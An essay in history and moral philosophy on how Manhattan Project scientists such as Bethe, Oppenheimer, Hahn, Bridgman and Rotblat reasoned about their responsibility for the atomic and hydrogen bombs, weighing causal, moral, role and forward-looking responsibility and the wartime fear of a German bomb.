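# Scientists' moral responsibility for the weapons they made: how Bethe, Oppenheimer and others reasoned about it

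## The scientists, the weapons and the meanings of responsibility

During the Second World War, physicists, chemists and engineers working for the United States government designed and built the first atomic bombs, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of them on Japanese cities. By the end of 1952, some of the same people had helped to make the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. They disagreed about how responsible they were for the results. Some held that the work had been necessary, or that elected officials should decide how it was used. Others said that the bomb would have been built without them. A few refused to take part, and a few spoke openly of guilt. Many held several of these views, either at once or at different times over the following decades.

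### From fission to the hydrogen bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium breaks into much lighter elements when neutrons strike it. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch confirmed the finding and told Niels Bohr, who reported it on 26 January 1939, according to the chronology in the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Physicists called the process fission. A splitting nucleus releases energy and neutrons, and if enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction sustains itself. People still disagree about how clearly anyone could foresee a weapon at that point.

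Even people who could imagine an atomic bomb doubted that anyone could build one in time for the war. Hans Bethe, a German refugee at Cornell University, turned down invitations to join the work for months. According to Garwin and Gottfried's *Hans in War and Peace* (2005), he thought the project a boondoggle because he did not believe it could get enough weapons-grade uranium. He changed his mind after seeing how close Enrico Fermi had come, in Chicago, to a self-sustaining chain reaction, which opened the way to plutonium as a second explosive. In the summer of 1942 Bethe joined a study group that J. Robert Oppenheimer had organised at Berkeley. Its members quickly concluded that nothing in principle prevented a fission bomb once somebody supplied the material. They spent much of their time discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would set off the fusion of light nuclei,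 even though the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb did not yet exist.

That laboratory was Los Alamos, which the government set up in New Mexico in March 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme. Most of the protest against using the bomb later came from another part of the project, the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago. Los Alamos designed two weapons. The uranium bomb used a short gun to fire one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium gave off too many stray neutrons for that method, so the plutonium bomb used a shell of high explosive to crush a ball of the metal from all sides.

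By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but the work continued. President Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, first learned of the project the next day, according to the National Park Service. Germany surrendered on 7 May. On 16 July, Los Alamos scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the desert, in what was called the Trinity test. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August. The two bombs killed more than a hundred thousand people. Japan surrendered five days after the Nagasaki bombing.

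The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* records that the United States put a plan for international control before the United Nations in June 1946, that Soviet opposition defeated it, and that in August Truman signed a law handing the project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer became chairman of the commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (GAC). After the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in August 1949, pressure grew in Washington for the hydrogen bomb, also called the Super, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The GAC advised against a crash programme, but Truman announced one at the end of January 1950. The existing design turned out not to work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that did in the spring of 1951, and the United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. In 1954 the commission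 put Oppenheimer through a security hearing, partly because of his stand on the hydrogen bomb, and took away his clearance.

### Six physicists

Oppenheimer, a theorist from a wealthy New York family, directed Los Alamos during the war. While he was a government adviser, security guards stood outside his office at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Bethe headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, then returned to Cornell after the war and continued to consult for the laboratory. He spoke out against the hydrogen bomb but then worked on it. A reviewer in American Scientist (2000) recalls that Bethe later described himself as its "midwife". Teller, a Hungarian refugee, was at first one of Bethe's closest friends. He worked under Bethe during the war but was preoccupied with the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, and Bethe complained that he did little for the division.

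Leo Szilard, another Hungarian, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He spent the war at the Met Lab and became a leader of the protest there. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team and left once he knew that the German programme had failed. He was the only physicist to do so, according to a review essay in the London Review of Books. Robert Wilson, an American barely thirty years old, ran the laboratory's experimental nuclear physics division and came to regret staying.

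*In the Shadow of the Bomb* (2000), by the physicist and historian Silvan Schweber, who had studied with Bethe, compares Bethe with Oppenheimer and presents Bethe as much the better man. Reviewers were less sure. The London Review of Books essay describes "adjacent shades of grey", and the reviewer in American Scientist objects that Schweber casts Bethe as the outsider and so neglects his important role on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. The reviewers seem to be right. Both men helped build the atomic bomb and opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, but Bethe, who was freer than Oppenheimer to speak and to stay away, then went back to Los Alamos to work on it.

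### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about the bomb often slide from one meaning of "responsible" to another, and a simple case helps to keep the meanings apart. Suppose an engineer designs a trigger for a bomb. Other people, whom she never meets, choose the target, and the bomb kills the inhabitants of a town. (The case is close to a real one. Mary Palevsky, who interviewed surviving Manhattan Project scientists for her book *Atomic Fragments* (2000), is the daughter of an electrical engineer who helped to build the trigger mechanism at Los Alamos and later had misgivings about Hiroshima.)

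The engineer is causally responsible for the deaths because her trigger contributed to them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a drunken sea captain who loses his ship and insists that the winter storms were responsible. Karin Boxer points out in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* that a storm really can be responsible in this causal sense, even though nobody blames it.

To call the engineer morally responsible is to make the further claim that others may properly praise her, blame her or ask her to answer for what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. Although he caused it, it is quite doubtful that he deserves blame. The engineer would be in the same position if her employer had falsely told her that the trigger was for blasting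 in quarries.

Role responsibility covers the duties that come with what Hart called "a distinctive place or office in a social organization". The engineer's job makes her responsible for a trigger that fires when it should and at no other time. Choosing targets is somebody else's job. But she has other roles, as a citizen and perhaps as a member of an advisory panel. Boxer argues that every normal adult also has a wider role, that of moral agent, and so has a standing duty to see that her own actions are morally acceptable. If that is right, the fact that choosing targets was not the engineer's job doesn't settle whether she should have built the trigger.

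The last kind is forward-looking responsibility, which van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, define as an obligation to see to it that something that has not yet happened comes about. After the war the engineer may be one of the few people who understand how such triggers go off by accident. She may have a duty to warn others, whether or not she did anything wrong in designing one. Van de Poel and Sand also distinguish having such a responsibility from taking it on, since people sometimes commit themselves to a cause when nobody could have required it of them. Bethe worked for decades for a ban on nuclear tests and against missile defence, and in 1995, at 88, he called on scientists in all countries to stop developing nuclear weapons. It would be a mistake to treat that record as an admission of guilt about 1945, because a person can think that building the bomb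 was right and also that those who understand it owe the public their help.

### Justification, excuse and denial

Someone who has to answer for a harm can justify it, excuse it or deny that the act was theirs. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, gives the example of a driver who hits a parked car. The owner should not blame him straight away, but can fairly expect an explanation. If the driver swerved to avoid a child, he has a justification, because hitting the car was the right thing to do in the circumstances. If his steering failed although he had maintained his own car carefully, he has an excuse, because he was not at fault even though there was no good reason to hit the parked car. If someone else was driving, or he had blacked out at the wheel, he can deny that the act was his at all. A driver who offers a justification or an excuse accepts that he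 has something to answer for.

The engineer could justify her work by saying that the bomb shortened a war and saved more people than it killed. She could excuse it by saying that officers had assured her they would bomb only a naval base, and that she had good grounds to believe them. She could deny responsibility outright if the bomb that fell on the town contained another firm's trigger. Real weapons scientists could seldom make so clear a denial. More often they granted that the bomb was partly their work but said that its use was not their doing. "Distancing" here means any way of placing responsibility for a weapon somewhere other than on oneself.

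People care which answer they give. John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, observes that justifications and excuses let a person keep his self-respect, because both present him as someone who acted reasonably. If he pleads instead that he did not know what he was doing, he gives that up. Oppenheimer came surprisingly close to such a plea in 1954, when he said that people go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about it afterwards.

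The line between justification and excuse is disputed. Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, considers a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief. Such a person has a justification if the rightness of an act depends on the evidence they had, but only an excuse if it depends on the facts. The distinction matters for the Manhattan Project because many of its scientists joined to forestall a German bomb that did not exist.

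### When blame is fair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) identifies three conditions for holding someone responsible that most philosophical accounts share: the person contributed to the outcome and had some control over it, could foresee it, and was free to act differently. *Gone with the Wind*, an article about contamination from genetically modified crops, includes wrongdoing among its conditions. Blame requires this further condition because a scientist who offers a justification may accept the other three and deny only that the act was wrong.

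None of the conditions is as simple as it looks. A contribution, for example, can count without being indispensable. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a chemical into a lake, and any two doses are enough to poison it. The lake would have been poisoned without any one of them, yet it seems wrong to let all three off. Large projects also raise what philosophers call the problem of many hands. According to a definition quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, this problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any single member responsible for it. The reviewer in the London Review of Books comes close to this view of the bomb, and thinks that even a reader who wishes nobody had built it will struggle to blame any particular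 scientist.

Foresight includes what a person should have known as well as what she did know. For the physicists, it changed quickly between 1938, when a chemist had only a curious result, and July 1945, when a division head had seen the Trinity test.

As for alternatives, Aristotle thought that threats reduce blame without always removing it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*. Rotblat's departure is fair evidence that a scientist could leave Los Alamos, though perhaps not that everyone could leave as easily. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a deeper doubt, about whether responsibility requires alternatives at all. He imagined a man, Jones, who decides on his own to do something that another man, Black, would have made him do had he wavered. Jones could not have avoided the act, but he still seems responsible because he did it for his own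 reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out critics' objections to the example at length. If the example holds up, it weakens any defence based on the bomb being inevitable, because the people who built it also had their own reasons.

In defending themselves, weapons scientists mostly denied one of these conditions or claimed that the act was right. Those who said "nobody could have known" denied foresight. Those who said "someone else would have built it" denied that their contribution mattered, and those who said "the president decided" denied control over the outcome. "We had no choice" is harder to place. A physicist who said this could mean that he acted rightly in an emergency or only that he acted understandably under pressure, and some probably meant both. Gardner has a similar difficulty with the driver of a fire engine who runs a red light on the way to a fire and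 causes a crash. A scientist who confesses guilt gives up all of these defences, at least for the part of the work he confesses to.

### Statements before and after the fact

The date of a statement affects what it can prove. A letter or report from the first half of 1945 is evidence of what its writers thought before anyone knew whether the bomb would work or how the war would end. The Franck Report, in which dissenting scientists proposed a demonstration of the bomb, dates from June 1945, a month before Trinity. Memoirs and interviews come from people who know how events turned out and have usually been asked the same questions before. When Palevsky first interviewed Bethe for her book, he had prepared two handwritten sheets listing his main arguments in the order he planned to make them. Hindsight misleads readers too. Herbert York, a Manhattan Project physicist who later worked for disarmament,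 complained to Palevsky that the first thing her generation learned about the bomb was that it had killed a great many people in Hiroshima, which was the last thing he learned about it. Early documents also have gaps, some due to secrecy. After Truman's announcement in 1950, an order barred government officials and staff from discussing the hydrogen bomb in public, so Oppenheimer's silence at the time is not evidence that he had accepted it, and he spoke of his "profound anguish" only later.

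## Discovering a fact and making a weapon

Scientists judge one another mainly on whether their findings are true. Some of the physicists who thought about the bomb concluded from this that scientists are responsible for the knowledge they produce, while politicians, generals and voters are responsible for how they use it. This argument is most convincing for Otto Hahn, who came upon fission while working on a chemistry problem and never built a bomb, and much less convincing for someone who went to New Mexico to build one. Even for Hahn, whether the argument holds depends a good deal on what a scientist could foresee at the time.

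### What physicists foresaw in 1939

The idea of an atomic weapon came decades before the discovery of fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace it to the first studies of radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps lacked only a detonator. Pierre Curie warned in his 1905 Nobel lecture that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands, though he expected knowledge to do more good than harm. By 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs into a novel. In 1916 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a public meeting he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace.

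In 1933 Rutherford said, with good reason, that anyone who talked of using atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". The year before, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each reaction gave off a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. James Chadwick, in the same laboratory, had also just identified the neutron, which has no charge and so can reach a nucleus without being pushed away. But nobody yet knew of a reaction that one neutron could start and that would supply more neutrons to keep it going, as fission was later found to do.

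When news of fission spread in early 1939, the idea of a bomb was therefore obvious. Badash and colleagues found that the possibility was common knowledge that year, but that few people thought hard about what it meant for their own conduct or for relations between countries. The three historians attribute this to nuclear physicists' assumption that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation. They neither blame nor absolve the physicists, and point out that scientists have no special foresight, only closer contact with the tools.

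This explanation doesn't fit everybody. In the second half of 1945 the Allies held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. In German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the physicist Erich Bagge recalls a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939, a week into the war. According to Bagge, somebody there called it an open question whether one ought to do such a thing, and Hans Geiger answered that if there was the slightest chance of success, it must be done. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, another prisoner, disputed this and said that half of those present had been against it. Either way, German scientists were already arguing about the work nine months after Hahn's experiment.

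Most nuclear physicists in 1939 could foresee that a bomb might be possible, but hardly any expected someone to finish one within six years. It was reasonable to doubt this, and Bethe, who understood the physics as well as anyone, still did well into the war.

### Hahn on the evening of Hiroshima

Shortly before dinner on 6 August 1945, the officer in charge at Farm Hall told Hahn that the BBC had announced that an atomic bomb had been dropped. According to the officer's report, Hahn was "completely shattered" and said he felt personally responsible for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people, because his discovery had made the bomb possible. He said he had contemplated suicide when he first realised what the discovery might lead to. The officer calmed him with a good deal of alcohol and took him down to dinner.

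That account is the officer's summary, but the recorded dinner conversation fits it. Hahn told the others that talk of bombs had once shattered him and that he had wanted to propose sinking all the world's uranium in the ocean. He had taken comfort when colleagues told him that a substance that absorbed neutrons made a bomb impossible. He had also thought a bomb was another twenty years away. Someone asked who was to blame, and a speaker the transcribers could not identify answered that Hahn was, possibly as a joke. When Heisenberg remarked that one could equally well call the bomb the quickest way of ending the war, Hahn said this consoled him.

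Hahn's discovery was among the causes of what happened at Hiroshima, but it is hard to see what he did wrong in December 1938. He and Fritz Strassmann thought they had made radium, and were surprised to find that the substance behaved like barium, an element little more than half as heavy. They could not have foreseen a use for an effect they did not expect to find. Once they had published, other laboratories could repeat the experiment within days, and Hahn had no more control over the consequences than any other reader of the journal.

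Hahn also claimed the whole discovery for himself. The physicist Lise Meitner had worked with him for some thirty years before she had to flee Germany in July 1938, and she and Otto Frisch then worked out what the experiment meant. Grygar (2019) notes in *Odvrácená strana legendy*, a Czech study of Hahn under the Nazis, that from early 1939 until his death Hahn denied that Meitner had contributed to the discovery. Because he regarded the discovery as his alone, he would naturally have felt that he carried all of the blame for it.

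Historians disagree about what Hahn did next. Grygar argues, partly from archives that opened in the 1990s, that he took an active part in wartime uranium research meant to lead to reactors and bombs. Trömel, in *Otto Hahn und die Kaiser-Wilhelm-Gesellschaft im Zerrspiegel neuerer Kritik*, rejects the charge that Hahn contributed to the development of nuclear weapons. If Grygar is right, from 1939 Hahn did more than make the discovery behind nuclear weapons. He had certainly helped make weapons earlier. From January 1915 he worked on poison gas under the chemist Fritz Haber, and he became one of Germany's chief specialists in bringing it into use. The work he blamed himself for that evening was the 1938 experiment, which is the hardest to blame him for of everything he did that bears on weapons.

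### Discoverers and inventors

Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, who were both at Farm Hall, had an answer to Hahn's distress, which Heisenberg gives in a chapter of his memoir *Physics and Beyond* on the responsibility of the scientist. On this view, a discoverer usually cannot know anything about a discovery's applications before making it, and even afterwards practical use may be too far off to predict. Luigi Galvani and Alessandro Volta could not have imagined the electrical industry, so nobody can hold them responsible for its uses and abuses. An inventor, by contrast, has a definite practical aim. He must believe it is worth reaching, and other people may fairly ask him to answer for it. But the memoir treats even his responsibility as limited, because he usually works on behalf of a community that wants the thing he is making.

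Heisenberg published the memoir in 1969 and reconstructed its conversations from memory, but he had certainly brooded on the subject. The astrophysicist Reimar Lüst, who spent his career in institutes that Heisenberg had led, writes in *Heisenberg and the Scientist's Responsibility* that Heisenberg brought it up in many conversations, especially with Weizsäcker. In the recordings from 6 August 1945, Heisenberg draws a similar contrast to make a point about surprise. He said at dinner that there was "a great difference between discoveries and inventions", because a discovery can surprise anyone, whereas an invention should surprise only people who have not worked on it. He found it odd to be so surprised after five years on the problem. The moral version of the contrast had an obvious appeal for the Germans at Farm Hall, because it comforted Hahn and placed responsibility for the bomb on the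 Americans and the British.

The distinction is sensible, but it combines a test of what a person could foresee with a test of what they were trying to do, and the two can give different results. Hahn passes both for his work in 1938, since he neither foresaw a bomb nor wanted one.

Szilard is a much more awkward case. Newspaper reports of Rutherford's "moonshine" speech had prompted his idea of a chain reaction, and he applied for a patent in 1934, though he knew of no element that would sustain the reaction. In effect, he had invented a process before anybody discovered the fact that would make it work. He saw that it might lead to explosives, so in 1936 he assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

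In March 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard and Walter Zinn observed at Columbia University in New York that splitting uranium releases fast neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. This was a finding of fact, like Hahn's detection of barium, but Szilard knew it might lead to a weapon. He had already urged Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris to keep such results out of the journals. The attempt at secrecy failed that spring when Joliot's group published its own measurements.

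Heisenberg could reply that he had said only "as a rule", and that Szilard was an exception. But he would then be conceding that discoverers are excused by their ignorance, not by the fact that they are discovering things. Szilard's efforts also show that a scientist who finds something dangerous must still decide whom to tell. He could not control what Joliot did, and one can argue about whether secrecy was wise, but he treated the release of knowledge as an act he had to answer for.

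Bethe both made discoveries and helped build weapons. In the late 1930s he worked out the nuclear reactions that make the stars shine, and it would be absurd to hold him responsible for the hydrogen bomb because of that work. At Los Alamos his division calculated how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, how a ball of metal would behave as explosives crushed it, and how large the explosion would be. These questions had true answers, and finding them took the same skill as the work on stars. But the laboratory wanted the answers in order to build a weapon, and Bethe knew it. By Heisenberg's test of aims, he was an inventor during the war, even if the daily work felt like physics.

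### Oppenheimer's "organic necessity"

On 2 November 1945, just after resigning as the laboratory's director, Oppenheimer spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists (the laboratory reprinted the speech in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*). He warned that what people say about their motives is not always adequate, then went through the motives people had given for joining the project.

Oppenheimer began with the fear that the enemy would get the bomb first, and the feeling in the early days that the war might be very hard to win without it. Both had worn off a little, he said, as it became clear that the Allies would win anyway. Some people had come out of curiosity and some from a sense of adventure, "and rightly so". Others argued that since atomic weapons were possible in principle, the world ought to know what they could do and deal with them, and that people would be readiest to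 try at the end of a terrible war. Finally, some believed that the United States offered the best chance of a reasonable outcome and the smallest chance of disaster. Oppenheimer said that he believed all of these things were true and had probably said them all himself.

Then he set them aside. The real reason, he told his audience, was that the work was "an organic necessity". Anyone who is a scientist, he said, "cannot stop such a thing". He supported this with some remarks about what scientists believe. Put as an argument, with the steps that he left unsaid, it runs like this:

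1. A scientist believes that it is good to find out how the world works.
2. A scientist also believes that it is good to give mankind the greatest possible power to control the world, and to let mankind use that power according to its own values.
3. Building the atomic bomb served these ends.
4. People who hold these beliefs cannot stop work that serves them.
5. So the scientists at Los Alamos, being scientists, could not have stopped.

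Nearly every scientist would accept Oppenheimer's opening premise about knowledge. Only his belief about power bears on the bomb, and it does not follow from the belief about knowledge, though he put them in the same sentence as if it did. A toxicologist can want very much to know how a poison stops the heart without wanting to supply it to anybody. A physicist can likewise think it good to know that nuclei split and still refuse to help make a bomb that can destroy a city.

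Oppenheimer had already ruled out the easiest repair to the argument, which is to say that making the bomb was a way of finding out how the world works. Earlier in the same speech he told his colleagues that their work had involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he did not feel they had "really learned, in a deep sense, very much" from following up fission. The bomb was "not an idea", he said, but "a development and a reality". He also called it "quite accidental in many ways" that scientists had made the weapons themselves as well as providing the foundation for them. If it was largely an accident that scientists made the weapons, being a scientist can hardly have made it necessary.

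One could reasonably object that whether a bomb will explode is also an important fact about the world, and this fits the political motive on Oppenheimer's list. But the Trinity test had already answered that question for the plutonium bomb, and the United States did not drop another on Nagasaki to learn physics. The laboratory also gave its results to one government rather than to "mankind at large", under a system of secrecy that Oppenheimer, in the same speech, described as striking at the root of what science is.

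Oppenheimer's meaning of "cannot" is also unclear. Scientists could stop, since Rotblat did, and Bethe was no less a scientist during the months when he stayed away. Oppenheimer may have meant only that the pull of the work was very strong, which is believable and close to what he later said about "technically sweet" problems. A strong pull might lessen the blame for doing something wrong, but it does not make the act right.

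Oppenheimer spoke about what had already happened as if there had been little to decide, but he accepted a large responsibility for what should happen next, so it would be unfair to read the speech as a plea of innocence. He criticised people who tried to "wiggle out" by dwelling on the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, and others who said that the bomb was just another weapon in a war already full of terrible bombing. He told his listeners that the issues involved them perhaps more than any other group in the world, that a scientist must be willing to take the consequences of spreading knowledge, and that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too". He also proposed an interim agreement between nations, with a joint atomic energy commission, a compulsory exchange of scientists and a rule that nobody make bombs.

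The setting may partly explain Oppenheimer's reasoning. In the autumn of 1945, scientists were resisting government control of their research, and Oppenheimer went straight from calling the work on the bomb an "organic necessity" to the evils of secrecy. He wanted to defend science as a way of life to people who had just used it to build a bomb, which would have been harder if he had treated the bomb as a departure from science.

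### Bridgman's refusal

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, dismissed talk of guilt. In 1948 *Time* quoted him as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." That year the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed his essay "Scientists and Social Responsibility" in the same issue as the lecture in which Oppenheimer said that physicists had known sin.

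Bridgman was more careful in the essay than in the magazine. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) explains that he set aside merely causal responsibility and defined moral responsibility as an obligation to see to it that society puts scientific discoveries to good use. Such an obligation gives scientists a duty to control what becomes of their discoveries, and gives society a right to demand this and to punish those who fail. Bridgman denied that society has any such right, because he thought society is only a collection of individuals, and in a free country one individual has no claim on another's labour without agreement. He also thought the demand would cripple research. Understanding nature takes everything a person has, and in accepting the challenge, he wrote, "man can dare to accept no handicaps". If the public wanted to control atomic energy, it already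 had politicians who could decide which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

Much of this is reasonable as a reply to people who wanted scientists to guarantee good uses for everything they discovered. Nobody could do that, and trying would leave scientists little time for research. The argument about rights is weaker. Most people think they have some duties to strangers that they never agreed to, such as pulling a drowning child out of a pond. Even if individuals have only a right to be left alone, as Bridgman believed, dropping a bomb on them violates it. A person could therefore agree with him that scientists have no duty to police the uses of their discoveries, and still blame them for knowingly helping with a wrongful attack.

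Bridgman had helped to make the bomb. He won the 1946 Nobel Prize for experiments at very high pressures, and Jalloh shows from declassified letters that Bridgman did similar experiments for Oppenheimer's project from late 1943. He measured how forms of uranium behave at up to 100,000 atmospheres, and in the spring of 1945 he made measurements on plutonium. The designers of the implosion bomb needed this kind of information because their weapon worked by squeezing metal. When the prize was announced, Bridgman told reporters that his war work had consisted of testing steel for armour plate, but Jalloh suspects he was not being candid.

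Jalloh does not think Bridgman's war work contradicts his philosophy. Bridgman objected to society imposing duties on scientists, but he had volunteered. He told Oppenheimer in 1942 that he wanted a more intensive war job, and he later wrote that in wartime everyone should contribute what they could. A scientist may choose, as an individual, to use science to serve some other project. This does seem to make Bridgman consistent. But if he measured plutonium as a citizen who wanted to win the war, he has to defend the measurements as a citizen and cannot appeal to the freedom of science.

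### Recklessness and negligence

Bridgman is one of the main thinkers the philosopher Heather Douglas criticizes in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She starts from everyone's duty to avoid recklessness and negligence. Recklessness is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with other people's safety, and negligence is failing to notice such a risk when one should have. We blame drivers, builders and doctors for both. Douglas asks why scientists should be exempt when they can foresee that their work may do harm.

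Douglas finds two possible answers in Bridgman. One is that knowledge is worth pursuing whatever the consequences, which almost nobody believes. The other is that worrying about consequences would burden scientists so heavily that the loss to knowledge would outweigh the harm prevented. She replies that scientists already consider consequences, sometimes as part of the science. Before Trinity, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Jalloh, following Douglas, describes this as Bethe's worry, but in the usual account Teller raised it in 1942 and Bethe did the calculations that made it look impossible. Nobody at Los Alamos seems to have thought the question interfered with the freedom of research.

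Jalloh defends Bridgman by narrowing the claim. For Bridgman, science is a project an individual takes up to understand the world, and it has its own values, above all honesty with oneself about the facts. Jalloh compares it to chess. A player who makes a poor move to teach his opponent something may be a good teacher, but he has partly failed as a chess player, because only the state of the board can justify a move. In the same way, moral and political considerations have no place in a scientist's reasons *as a scientist*, though the same person may have other projects and reasons.

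This works well for deciding what is true. A physicist who reported a false value for the critical mass because he hated the idea of a bomb would have failed as a physicist. But it cannot settle whether to build the bomb. A chess player who smells smoke should leave the table, even though nothing in chess gives him a reason to. Jalloh more or less grants this. He places responsibility for the results of research outside science proper, but he does not deny that it exists. He also says, in a footnote, that the person nearest to a drowning child has no special duty from being nearest, only the general duty to save the child and the best chance of doing it. Physicists in 1939 were in much the same position. It makes little practical difference whether their duty to think about the bomb came from being physicists or from being people who understood fission.

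Douglas and Bridgman were also closer in practice than their theories suggest. In March 1946 Bridgman wrote to Bethe about Operation Crossroads, the atomic bomb tests planned for Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that summer. He feared that the argument that the ocean would not explode might be weak, and that scientists were allowing "a stupendous chance" without doing everything they could to rule it out, which is very nearly a charge of recklessness. But his main reason for concern was unusual. He worried less about the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men", than about what would happen if the ocean survived and the public later learned of the gamble. He thought the public might then turn against science and suppress it.

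Douglas's standard gives fairly clear results for the discoverers. Chadwick was neither reckless nor negligent when he found the neutron in 1932, and neither was Hahn when he found fission in 1938. Joliot knowingly took a risk when he published his neutron measurements in the spring of 1939, after Szilard's warning. Whether the risk was unreasonable depends on how likely a bomb then seemed and how much good he could expect from atomic power. The standard is less useful for Los Alamos, because recklessness and negligence are faults in people who let harm happen while trying to do something else. Bethe and Oppenheimer were trying to make a destructive weapon and took great care to ensure that it worked, so they needed a good enough reason for wanting one.

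## Fear of a German bomb as a justification

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos said they wanted a bomb because Germany might build one first. This was a good reason in 1942, but it was much weaker by the end of 1944 and no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Nearly everyone kept working anyway. The danger from Germany explains why they joined, but anyone who defends what they did also has to explain why they stayed.

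### The argument in 1942

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. German scientists might be able to build an atomic bomb.
2. If Germany alone had one, Hitler could use it to win the war.
3. The Allies could prevent this only by having a bomb of their own.
4. A Nazi victory would be so terrible that preventing it justified building such a weapon.
5. So it was right to build it.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were still in Germany. A physicist who spoke to the Boston public broadcaster WGBH recalled that he and his colleagues did not know where the two men stood politically and saw no reason why they would fail. At Princeton, Eugene Wigner thought that Germany would probably build the first bomb. In July 1939 he and Szilard urged Albert Einstein to write a warning, according to Princeton Alumni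 Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb*.

Few of the scientists needed persuading that a Nazi victory would be disastrous. Robert Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, says in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he had expected such a victory to bring "a thousand years of dark ages".

The step about prevention is less secure, because an Allied bomb could prevent a German victory in two ways. The Allies might finish first and use the bomb to win the war, or they might keep it in reserve and threaten to retaliate if Hitler used his. Rotblat held the second view, which let him think of himself as building a weapon so that nobody would use one. But a threat of retaliation deters only someone who cares about the consequences, and a dictator about to lose everything may not. Anyone who doubted that Hitler would care had to rely on finishing first, which meant being willing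 to drop the bomb.

Rotblat (2001) writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that the Germans had practically abandoned their project as early as 1942, so there was almost nothing to deter. *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, a first-person account in Times Higher Education by one of the scientists, attributes the abandonment to wrong calculations and faulty experiments, and adds that the Allied scientists did not know this at the time. Whether their mistaken fear justifies their work or only excuses it, it is hard to blame them for starting, at least if they took the fear seriously and could not easily check it.

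### How Bethe and Rotblat came to join

Bethe did not object to war work in general. After France fell in 1940 he looked for some, although he was still an enemy alien. Garwin and Gottfried describe how he studied the way shells penetrate armour, then wrote a paper with Teller on shock waves, which the government classified so promptly that the two men lost access to it. After Pearl Harbor he became an American citizen and joined the radar project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He thought radar was the technology most likely to help win the war, and he objected to the bomb because he thought it would not be ready in time.

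Fifty years after Hiroshima, he told a reporter how he had changed his mind. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, he says that after seeing Fermi's stacks of graphite in Chicago he was "reasonably sure" that a bomb could be made, "but what a terrible thing to do". He also recalls an enormous fear that Hitler would get it first.

Until Bethe saw Fermi's work, he thought that nobody could make a bomb during the war, so he had no reason to fear a German one. The work convinced him that the Americans could make one, which meant that the Germans might too. His late arrival is therefore consistent with the German-bomb argument, and even makes it more believable as his reason. It is less certain that he already felt in 1942 what he said about the terribleness of the bomb in 1995, after half a century of living with the results.

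Early in 1939, while still in Warsaw, Joseph Rotblat found that fission releases neutrons, and he worked out that a chain reaction could finish in less than a millionth of a second and so cause a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he says he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples, and he had read a German article on fission that ended by mentioning military uses.

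That August, after moving to Liverpool to work under Chadwick, he went back to Warsaw and took the problem to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. He tells the story in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989. Wertenstein looked over the calculations and found nothing wrong with them. He would not advise Rotblat whether to work on a bomb, saying it was a matter for Rotblat's own conscience, but said he would not do it himself. Rotblat returned to England on almost the last train through Germany, without his wife, who was too ill to travel. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland. He decided that this danger outweighed his scruples, went to Chadwick and proposed the work.

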